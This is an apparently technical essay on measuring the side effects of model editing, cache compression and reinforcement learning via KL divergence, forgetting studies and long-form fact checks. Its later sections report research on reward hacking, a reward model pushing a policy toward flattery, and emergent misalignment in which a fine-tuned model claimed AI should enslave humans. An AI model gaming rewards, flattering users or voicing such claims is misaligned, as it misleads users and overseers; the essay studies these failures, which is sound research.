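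The divergence is zero after token 40, even though half the answers now go on to describe a park in Rome, because the base model would continue the same way once "Rome" is in the prefix. KL divergence measures where two models' next-token distributions differ, but not how serious the consequences are. If the model's next action is to book a hotel near the park, the divergence is still 0.49 nats, even if the booking sends someone to the wrong country.

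### A harm that becomes a hundred times more common

Now suppose that the base model gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of 10,000 responses and the modified model in 1 of 100. On this event alone, the divergence with the base model first is

$$0.0001 \ln\frac{0.0001}{0.01} + 0.9999 \ln\frac{0.9999}{0.99} \approx 0.009 \text{ nats}$$

With the modified model first, the divergence is about 0.036 nats, four times the first figure, because this order weights the harm by its new frequency. Both figures are minimums for the whole response. The divergence equals the minimum if the intervention changes only how often the model gives dangerous advice, and leaves the relative frequencies within the dangerous responses, and within the safe ones, unchanged. Averaged over 400 tokens, the minimums are 0.00002 and 0.00009 nats per token.

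Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound for events as rare as this. At 0.009 nats, it shows only that the rate of harm cannot have risen by more than about 7 percentage points. The exact two-outcome formula gives a tighter bound, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, notes that a computer can solve it numerically for the largest possible $q$. If the whole-response divergence is 0.0002 nats, with the base model as the first argument, a harm that started at 1 in 10,000 can have risen to at most 4.5 in 10,000, compared with 101 in 10,000 under Pinsker's inequality.

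So a divergence budget can protect against rare harms if it covers whole responses and is small enough. A budget of 0.01 nats per response would be too large, because it would permit the hundredfold increase when the base model is the first argument of the divergence.

### Small steps that add up: VeriCache

Compressing a language model's KV cache to save memory has effects that closely parallel the side effects of targeted changes. The cache stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the program doesn't have to compute them again as the model writes. Compressing it leaves the weights alone but slightly changes the next-token distributions, and the developer hopes that the answers will stay the same. *VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how these changes build up over long outputs.

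One study used a method called KVzip to compress a model's key-value cache to a quarter of its size, then measured the divergence from the full-cache model. The total divergence grew roughly linearly, by about 0.023 nats per token, and reached about 6 nats after 250 tokens. The difference looks negligible at a single step, where the compressed model gives the full-cache model's chosen token 98% of its original probability on a geometric average.

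A separate experiment tested the same compression on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a programming model. All scores are relative to the model's scores without compression. On a function-calling task, the F1 score, which gives partial credit for matching tokens, stayed above 75%, but function-call accuracy, which requires every function name and argument to match exactly, fell below 10%. One wrong character in an argument makes the whole call wrong but barely affects F1. On a coding task, F1 also stayed above 75%, while the share of outputs in the valid format for a code change fell almost to zero.

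The damage can also take a while to appear. In one example, Yao and colleagues asked a model to add a new feature to a codebase of about 280,000 characters. With the compressed cache, the model went clearly wrong only after about 200 lines.

The accuracy scores and the 6 nats come from different experiments, so they don't show how much accuracy a model loses at 6 nats. Cache compression is also not one of the four interventions, so direct evidence about those has to come from tool-call tests of edited, unlearned or steered models. The chain rule arithmetic still applies, because it holds for any two models that generate one token at a time.

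For a typical response by the full-cache model, the compressed model's probability of producing the same response is about $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025, times the full-cache model's own. The paper incorrectly describes this likelihood ratio as the probability that the compressed model produces the full-cache model's output, although the proof in its appendix states it correctly. That probability is usually far smaller, because even the full-cache model is unlikely to write the same 250 tokens twice when it samples at random.

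### Measuring divergences this small

A budget of 0.0002 nats may be smaller than the error of the measurement. The VeriCache system drafts text with the compressed cache, checks each token against the full cache and corrects any that differ, so its output should match the full-cache output exactly. Yao and colleagues still measured divergences of up to 0.01 nats, 50 times the budget, and attribute them to hardware that doesn't give exactly the same results on every run.

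Rounding error can also distort a small measured divergence. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. When two distributions are almost equal, the standard formulas subtract large numbers to get a tiny result, and the rounding errors in those numbers can exceed the result. For common single-variable distributions with a true divergence near 0.0000001 nats, more than 85% of the values computed in 32-bit arithmetic were off by at least 1%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same happened near 0.001 nats. At smaller divergences, about 30% of the results were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

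PyTorch's separate function for lists of probabilities, the input needed to compare next-token distributions, also lost accuracy when the lists were nearly equal. A budget of 0.0002 nats over 400 tokens allows 0.0000005 nats per token, which is close to the range where 32-bit arithmetic becomes inaccurate and far inside that range for 16-bit arithmetic.

The paper addresses these rounding errors by calculating the divergence directly from the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, with a formula whose terms can't be negative. The usual fix, replacing negative results with zero, misses the many wrong results that are positive. Switching to higher precision at the last step doesn't solve the problem either, because rounding has already made the model's probabilities less accurate.

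### Large divergence without harm

A large divergence can also come from a harmless change. Suppose a model is writing a program and has to name a variable. The base model picks `count` with a probability of 0.99 and `total` with 0.01, and the modified model reverses these probabilities. The divergence at this token is about 4.5 nats, nine times that of the wrong city at token 40, but the program works equally well with either name. Later uses of the variable add almost nothing to the divergence, because both models will repeat the name already in the prefix.

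An appendix to *TISD* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, suggests that such differences are common. It compares a model with a copy that is given extra information, such as a correct solution to the same problem. In programs that failed their tests, the single token with the largest divergence between the two accounted for 9% to 20% of the response's total divergence, depending on model size.

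For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, GPT-5.4 classified 70% of these tokens as comments, reasoning or other text outside the code, and only 12% as part of the algorithm. The two models usually predicted the same kind of token, such as two different variable names or two wordings of a comment. Replacing just this token with the one the informed copy predicted repaired at most 1.7% of the failed programs. This indicates that the largest divergence was rarely where the bug was, but it doesn't prove that the differences were harmless, since these programs had already failed.

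But a tester can't ignore names and comments. When the 8-billion-parameter model rewrote the rest of its answer after the replaced token, 9.9% of the programs passed, compared with 1.7% when it rewrote the rest after its own token. In one case, the replacement changed the variable name `j` to `k` in the reasoning before the code, and the model then chose a different algorithm that avoided the original bug.

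Divergence can also come from improvements. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) examines 28 versions of a Qwen model and 41 of a Devstral model, quantized to various levels of precision. Across all versions, higher per-token divergence went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. But among the versions closest to the original, with a divergence of at most 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 nats for Devstral, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

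Within that group, divergence did correlate with the number of tasks whose outcome differed from the original model's (0.94 and 0.55), but some of those tasks went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. This is also a reason to distrust a stable score when studying side effects, because a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has changed its behaviour on 20 questions.

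*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to models and found that they all kept their original accuracy in reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding and retrieval as long as the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats. This may be a sensible limit for noise, but average accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, and a targeted intervention may do all its damage in one place. The description that moves the Champ de Mars to Rome in half of all answers has an average divergence of 0.005 nats per token, so it would pass the same limit.

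## Divergence over whole responses and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the only one of the four interventions whose usual training objective includes a divergence over whole responses. For each prompt, training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the average reward minus a penalty for the divergence of the model $\pi$ from the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Both distributions in the KL term are over complete responses, so by the chain rule the term adds up the next-token divergences at every position with equal weight, on text generated by the model in training.

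The penalty therefore accounts for divergence anywhere in a response. It can still fail to limit side effects, because it covers only the training prompts and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

### What the penalty allows

The objective has an exact solution, which Chen, Razin and colleagues give in *Retaining by Doing* (2026):

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

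The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a number that depends only on its reward. Chen and colleagues used rewards of 0 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.05. At the optimum, the odds of a correct response would be $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the original odds. A model that originally answered correctly once in a million attempts would answer correctly 99.8% of the time. The divergence would be about 13.8 nats, giving a penalty of 0.69, while the expected reward would rise by almost 1.

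Real training runs may stop far short of this optimum, partly because a model that never happens to write the correct answer gets no reward for it. But the formula also applies to flaws in the reward. Suppose the network that scores answers gives flattering ones 0.2 more than equally good plain ones, and the base model flatters the user in 1% of its answers. With the same $\beta$, the optimal model flatters the user in 36% of its answers.

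The intended change also adds to the divergence. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that the distribution closest to the base model, among those that contain only correct answers, drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Its divergence from the base model, with the modified model as the first argument, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the base model's success rate. If the base model is right a quarter of the time, the divergence is 1.39 nats. That is thousands of times the limit of 0.0002 nats that keeps every event's probability within one percentage point of its original value, so such a strict limit makes sense only on prompts where the intervention should change nothing.

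### Forgetting and RL's Razor

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared two ways of training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on fixed example answers, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model's own correct answers. They used no KL penalty with either method, trained dozens of models with different settings, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Both methods reached similar scores on the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning left earlier abilities almost unchanged.

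Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment to find out what determines forgetting. They first trained a small network on two tasks together: recognising types of clothing in pictures, and telling whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an even digit, so many different output distributions were equally correct. They then trained the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. This gave them about 500 versions of the network for each training method, including checkpoints from the middle of training.

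The best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit task with the original network as the first argument. Its $R^2$ was 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. With the arguments reversed, as in the usual penalty, $R^2$ was 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an $R^2$ of at most 0.58. In the language models, KL predicted forgetting less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

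A relationship like this could arise merely because more aggressive training increases both quantities. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also changed the training target, calculating which correct digit labels were closest to the original network's predictions and using those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. In this small setting, the distance between the new answers and the old ones seems to have mattered more than the training algorithm.

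This is good evidence that staying close to the base model reduces forgetting, but it isn't evidence that the KL penalty does. The models trained with reinforcement learning stayed close without a penalty because they learned from answers they already gave fairly often. Chen and colleagues tested the penalty directly by training with $\beta = 0.05$ and with $\beta = 0$. Removing it made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

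They also found that supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting if the model wrote fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data. This supports the view that on-policy text provides most of the protection against forgetting. However, in a simulation that used bell curves to represent old and new knowledge, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

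### Where the correlation weakens

Chen and colleagues checked whether KL on the new task predicts forgetting in their own runs and found a correlation of only 0.52. An $R^2$ of 0.71, by comparison, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84 between the fitted curve and the data. The table gives their results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. KL is computed with the base model as the first argument, and the drop is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

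| New task | Supervised, on the model's own answers | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | KL 52.4, drop 6.9 | KL 61.1, drop 26.2 | KL 2.6, drop 1.6 |
| General knowledge | KL 39.3, drop 34.6 | KL 48.4, drop 28.9 | KL 4.1, drop 0.3 |
| Countdown | KL 796.7, drop 25.3 | KL 1,254.7, drop 24.2 | KL 70.6, drop −0.6 |

Part of the weakness comes from pooling tasks with very different KL values. Reinforcement learning on Countdown had a higher KL than either supervised run on general knowledge, yet it caused no forgetting. The paper also gives nine results for a small Qwen model. With these included, each task has six runs across the two models, and the correlation within a task is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two.

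These higher figures mostly reflect the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Between the two supervised methods, the run with the larger KL showed *less* forgetting in four of six comparisons. KL could therefore distinguish a method that did little damage from one that did a lot, but it was a poor guide to which of two damaging methods did more.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found even less of a pattern in supervised training on documents. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, they trained models on invented news stories and on biomedical texts. Their proposed method, context distillation, teaches a model to predict text without a document in its context as it would with the document there. For two of the models, they compared several training methods and correlated average per-token KL on the training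 data with the loss of skill in following instructions and in mathematics. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 for the news stories and from −0.55 to 0.39 for the biomedical texts.

Each of these correlations comes from only six points, so it has to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about RL's Razor, whether they are positive and support it or negative and count against it.

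Adding a KL penalty to ordinary supervised fine-tuning also gave mixed results in the study. After training on the news stories, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score fell from 50% to 24% without the penalty and to 28% with it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's instruction-following score stayed at 85% after ordinary training on the biomedical texts but fell to 81% with the penalty.

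### A bound that needs the old tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that these studies measure KL in the wrong place. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be a model's average reward on an old task, $\tilde{\pi}$ the model before the new training and $\pi$ the model after it. They prove that

$$|\eta(\tilde{\pi}) - \eta(\pi)| \le B \sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\, \bar{D}}$$

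where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens and $\bar{D}$ is the average per-token divergence with the old model first. The proof combines Pinsker's inequality with the chain rule. It requires $\bar{D}$ to come from the old task's prompts and from prefixes that the old model writes. The usual penalty uses the new task's prompts, the new model's prefixes and the opposite order.

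If answers are scored as right or wrong, $B$ is 1 and the bound is exactly as strict as the earlier one for whole responses.

The divergence on a new task need not match the divergence on an old one, so the first can predict forgetting well in one setting and badly in another. This explains much of the disagreement about forgetting. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues varied how they trained one small network on one task, and stronger training probably changed its behaviour on both tasks together. Chen and colleagues pooled results from different models and tasks, and the relation between the two divergences is likely to vary across them.

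But the bound only sets a maximum on forgetting. A model can change a lot on an old task, for example by wording its answers differently, without losing any accuracy. The bound therefore can't explain why some runs with a larger KL forgot less, and with only six points per correlation, that pattern may be due to chance. A direct test would compute KL on both the new and the old tasks for the same runs and compare how well each predicts forgetting.

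Luo and colleagues also trained vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in a row. They conclude that a KL penalty on the current task makes models learn less without reliably improving what they retain. The table shows results for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without the penalty.

| Model | KL penalty | Average accuracy right after training on each task | Average accuracy at the end | Difference |
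|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | No | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 points |
| 2 billion parameters | Yes | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 points |
| 4 billion parameters | No | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| 4 billion parameters | Yes | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |

These results are more favorable to the penalty than the paper's conclusion is. In both models, accuracy fell less after the initial training when the penalty was used. The larger model ended up more accurate with the penalty than without it, but the smaller one ended up less accurate because it had learned so much less during the initial training.

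The results also contradict the idea that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. On a set of outside benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score dropped from 59.5% before training to 53.1% after GRPO without the penalty. Luo and colleagues' method, which discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, raised it to 64.3%. The method also kept the divergence on earlier tasks much lower than GSPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, did. This fits the bound, although it doesn't prove that the lower divergence caused the better scores.

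### Reward hacking and the states a policy reaches

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this by keeping the model near behaviour for which the reward is a good guide. A language model is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The usual penalty compares the probabilities two policies give to actions, but *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that it should instead compare the states, or situations, in which the policies end up.

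One of their examples is a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which a policy monitors glucose levels and gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the training reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. The trained policy learns to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. At any moment the two policies have similar action probabilities, but the small reductions add up, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

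To capture this, Laidlaw and colleagues use the *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The sum is the share of time the policy spends in that state taking that action, with later steps counting less because $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. In the insulin example, the occupancy measures of the two policies are far apart because one patient spends most of the time at glucose levels that the other rarely reaches.

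The action penalty fails in a similar way to per-token KL, which is diluted in a long text. The paper's penalty is a weighted average over steps. If 1,000 decisions about insulin each differ by 0.005 nats, a plain average is 0.005 nats but the total is 5 nats, which allows almost any change in the patient's condition. The total does limit how far the states can shift, by the chain rule, because the simulated body reacts to a given dose the same way under both policies. But limiting the total also penalises changes in action that don't affect the patient.

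Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Chi-squared divergence penalises situations that are rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose the new policy spends 10% of its time in a situation where the base policy spends 1%. This adds 0.23 to the KL divergence and 0.9 to chi-squared. If the base policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, the contributions are 0.69 and about 100.

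The chi-squared divergence also leads to a guarantee. Suppose the training reward and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the situations that the base policy visits, and measure both in standard deviations. The training reward then equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder that is unrelated to it under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the training reward must come from the true reward:

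$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{training gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a training gain of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

In the insulin simulator, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands, where higher is better), and training without any penalty lowered it to −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, which avoided the large drop but didn't improve on the base policy. A KL penalty on occupancy measures gave −48.9, and a chi-squared penalty on them gave −47.6. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from comparing states rather than from replacing KL with chi-squared. Each penalty's result uses the weight that gave the best true reward, which a developer usually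 can't observe.

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action. Laidlaw and colleagues could therefore only compare KL with chi-squared in this setting. KL scored 16.8, with a spread of 0.27 between runs, and chi-squared scored 16.9. They expect the distinction between actions and states to matter once developers train models on multi-turn conversations or tool use, where the next state also depends on a user or a program.

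Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, question whether a suitable penalty weight exists. They propose a rival method and, as a side experiment, test the occupancy penalty in four gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one, the agent should prefer diamonds to rocks, but a switch raises the recorded reward for a rock from −1 to +10.

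They compared three policies in each world: a safe reference policy, a policy that hacks the recorded reward, and the desired policy, which they trained on the true reward. They scored each policy by its recorded reward minus $\lambda$ times its divergence from the reference, and looked for a penalty weight $\lambda$ at which the desired policy scored highest. Suppose the recorded rewards are 10 for the reference policy, 14 for the desired policy and 30 for the hacking policy, and the divergences are 2 for the desired policy and 4 for the hacking policy. The desired policy beats the reference only if $\lambda$ is below 2 and beats the hacking policy only if $\lambda$ is above 8, so no weight makes it score highest.

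Opryshko and colleagues used two divergences and two ways of turning what the agents had learned into policies in each of the four worlds, which gave 16 combinations. They ran each combination ten times. In nine combinations, no run had a weight that put the desired policy first, and every run had one in only two combinations. No run in the world with the diamonds had such a weight.

This test only ranks three fixed policies. Training an agent with the penalty might produce a fourth policy that improves a little without hacking. Both papers used versions of a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. Laidlaw and colleagues trained with the chi-squared occupancy penalty there and raised the true reward from 5.9 to 9.2, while Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable weight in at most three runs out of ten. The papers also used different reference policies. A penalty can separate a useful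 improvement from a hack only if the improvement is closer to the reference policy, and the gridworld results show that it isn't always closer.

### A few tokens can carry the change

Reinforcement learning often barely changes most next-token distributions. *Sparse but Critical*, the March 2026 paper on this pattern, also tested whether the few tokens that do change matter. In its cross-sampling experiment, one model writes a response, but the other supplies the token at selected places where the two diverge. A small share of tokens from the trained model was enough for the base model's responses to recover the gains from training, while a similarly small share from the base model lowered the trained model's performance to about the base model's level.

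Each swapped token stays in the prefix, so it can change every token that follows. The result is therefore compatible with *TISD*, which found that replacing a single divergent token in a faulty program, without rewriting the rest, rarely repaired it.

The experiment is another reason to distrust per-token averages when measuring side effects, because a few tokens could contain the entire effect of the training, wanted or not. But the experiment measured gains in reasoning, so it does not show that harmful changes are equally concentrated.

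### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. As a side effect, the model also behaved badly outside programming. On a selection of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

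In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Training on these examples did not cause the same broad misbehaviour, so the insecure code alone does not explain it. A plausible explanation is that only the first set of examples taught the model something general about what kind of assistant it was. A locality test containing only programming questions would have missed the change.

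*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, August 2025) tested a KL penalty as one of several safeguards that a company could add to a fine-tuning service. The penalty reduced the broad misalignment, but it also hindered models on harmless tasks that required answers far from the base model's.

Both results follow because the penalty penalizes every departure from the base model, whatever its purpose. If the base model gives the desired kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts, a model that always gives it has a divergence of at least 6.9 nats. This minimum is the same whether the new behavior is a harmless skill or a habit of writing insecure code.

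## Testing long answers and reasoning

A divergence can show that a model's answers have changed, but a tester has to read the answers to learn whether they got worse. Reading them also separates two failures that a single score can mix up. Suppose an edit is meant to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edit has failed if the model writes an article that puts the tower in Rome in its first sentence and in Paris in its fifth. If the article gives the tower a new height, the edit has done damage elsewhere, and only this second failure is a side effect. The error types in *DocMEdit* (2025), a benchmark for updating whole documents, cover both failures, since a model may ignore the new fact, invent content or change the style.

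### Checking an answer claim by claim

For the edit that moves the tower to Rome, a test of long answers could go as follows:

1. Choose prompts that force the model to use related facts. One might ask for an article about the Champ de Mars that covers its city, its country, nearby landmarks and restaurants.
2. Before generating anything, write down which facts the edit should change, which it should leave alone and which are debatable, such as the park's city.
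3. Let the base model and the modified model answer freely until they stop by themselves, several times per prompt and with the same sampling settings.
4. Split each answer into claims that state one thing each, and replace words such as "it" with the name they stand for.
5. Check each claim against reliable sources and against the base model's answers. Count claims about the edit separately from claims about facts it should have left alone.
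6. For each model, plot the share of false claims about those other facts against the claim's position in the answer.

Software can do most of the splitting and checking. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker called BAFE, in which a language model splits the answer into claims and compares each one with a Wikipedia page. BAFE searches Google only for claims that the page doesn't support. On 786 claims from biographies, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time. FActScore, an older checker that relies on a single Wikipedia page, agreed 70% of the time. SAFE, which relies on Google, agreed 84% of the time at seven times BAFE's cost.

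Even at 89% agreement, about one verdict in nine differs from the human one, and by BAFE's count only 5% to 10% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies were false, so a single verdict of "false" is weak evidence. Comparing two models with the same checker is more reliable, as long as the checker makes similar mistakes on both. The checker also compares claims with the real world, so it would mark "The tower is in Rome" as false even when the edit was meant to produce that claim. The tester has to remove such claims before counting damage.

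The edited model's error curve needs to be compared with the base model's, because unmodified models also make more errors later in an answer. In the biographies by GPT-4o, 97% of the claims in the first sentence were correct, compared with 92% in the second and 91% in all sentences after the first. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it knows well. When they put errors into the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, the rest of the biography was as accurate as before. An edit could have wider effects than a wrong date, but a rising error curve in an edited model doesn't by itself show that the edit caused the rise.

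Differences in answer length can also distort the plot, because only long answers have claims at late positions. If the modified model tends to write less, the two curves will cover different prompts at those positions, so the tester should compare only positions that both models reach on the same prompt.

### LEME and factual drift

Rosati and colleagues developed the first detailed protocol for evaluating long answers by edited models, LEME (long-form evaluation of model editing). It measures whether the edit failed and whether it caused damage elsewhere. For each edit, the model writes two articles, one about the edited subject and one about a closely related entity, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Champ de Mars. The researchers used the database Wikidata to find the entity that shares the most properties with the subject and its original answer. Each prompt lists properties that the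 article must cover, without giving their values. The dataset contains 7,389 pairs of prompts.

Raters read both articles and answer nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions cover:

- edit consistency, or whether the articles fit the new fact;
- factual consistency, or whether the old facts are still true in them;
- internal consistency, or whether the articles contradict themselves or each other;
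- whether they stay on topic;
- whether they sound natural.

Eight graduate students rated three versions of an article for each of 12 edits. An unedited Llama 2 chat model wrote one version, the same model wrote another after a ROME edit, and people wrote the third as if the new fact were true. The human articles scored highest. The edited model's articles scored below the unedited model's on most questions, including factual consistency.

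To test more methods, Rosati and colleagues trained a smaller language model, DeBERTa, to give the ratings, using 7,164 ratings by GPT-4 and the students' own ratings. The table shows DeBERTa's average scores for the Llama 2 chat model on 300 edits, next to the usual short-form locality score, which covers only the first few tokens after a prompt. MEND uses a second network to turn a new fact into a weight change, and IKE puts the fact in the prompt without changing the weights.

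| Method | New fact holds, subject article | Old facts hold, subject article | Old facts hold, related article | Short-form locality on three sets of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | – |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 52–76% |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 92–99% |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 73–95% |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 96–99% |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 94–98% |

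Rosati and colleagues call the loss of old facts *factual drift* and conclude that ROME and MEMIT cause much more of it than other methods. On Llama 2, however, fine-tuning caused about as much drift. On the older GPT-J, fine-tuning caused little drift, but it also barely made the edit. MEND may likewise have caused little drift on Llama 2 because it often failed to make the edit.

Factual drift also includes some changes that the edit requires. For example, the survey instructions give the lowest rating to an article that puts the tower in Italy when the old fact was that it stands in France. These required changes can't explain all of ROME's drift, because the human writers had to make the same changes and still preserved more old facts than ROME did.

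ROME and MEMIT had almost the highest short-form locality and the lowest factual consistency, while IKE had the lowest locality and kept the old facts about as well as the unedited model. Across individual edits, factual and internal consistency had almost no correlation with any short-form score (between −0.08 and 0.05). LEME's articles differ from short-form locality tests in content as well as length, because they cover the edited subject and a close relative, whereas the short tests use less closely related facts. The results therefore don't establish that short tests miss damage that appears only in long text. A cleaner test would cover the same facts both in short questions and within an article.

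Unreliable ratings also push correlations towards zero. Overall agreement between the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.348, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.55 for edit consistency, 0.21 for factual consistency and −0.02 for internal consistency. We can therefore conclude little from the near-zero correlations for internal consistency, because the raters agreed no better than chance.

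A second test better supports the finding of factual drift. Four of the researchers judged whether an article supported or contradicted specific statements, such as the year the tower was completed, with an agreement of about 0.65. A classifier trained on their judgements was right 85% of the time on new examples. By its labels, ROME and MEMIT also contradicted more of the old facts. Checking articles claim by claim was therefore more reliable than rating them as a whole.

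The models are old, though, ranging from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2, and GPT-4 is tested only with the new fact in its prompt. Each test also covers only one edit and one related entity, so the results provide little evidence about effects on more distant topics or the effects of many edits to the same model.

A test of only the first few words would miss some of the failures that Rosati and colleagues found. After a MEMIT edit, an article about an actor starts with his correct surname, Delon, but later calls him Deloy and then Deloyg. Another MEMIT edit put Milan in Japan. The resulting article first calls Milan the capital of Japan, which fits the edit, but then describes the parliament and governor of Tokyo as if the two cities were one. These examples come from the 20 lowest-rated samples for each method and model, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

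### What short-form scoring hides

*The Mirage of Model Editing*, in which Yang and colleagues compared teacher forcing with free generation, mainly measures whether the edit itself fails. Its headline result is a drop in scores from about 96% to 38.5%, and its controlled tests on Llama-3-8B show how a gap that large can arise. Each successive row of the table changes one more part of the scoring and keeps the earlier changes. GRACE stores edits in a separate lookup table and applies one when the input closely matches the edited question.

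| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instruction before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own output | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

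Letting the model decide when to stop lowered the scores of ROME, MEMIT and WISE more than removing teacher forcing did. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the evaluation changes were made, but the last row is closest to what a user would see.

The last row also partly reflects damage, because the judge rejects an answer that adds a contradiction or repeats itself. One edited model was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon. Its answer began with the target, "April 1st", so the edit worked, but the continuation added a new error, that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

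The paper separately measures damage outside the edit by asking unrelated questions. For single edits to Llama-3-8B, switching from short-form scoring to free generation lowered ROME's locality from 98% to 92% and that of a fine-tuning method from 92% to 61%. On CounterFact, however, WISE's locality rose from 85% to 93%. After 1,000 edits in a row, average locality under free generation was only 21% across methods and models. GRACE kept a perfect locality score, but its edits succeeded only about 2% of the time. These questions have short answers, so they can't show how damage develops over a long passage.

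### Errors in the reasoning

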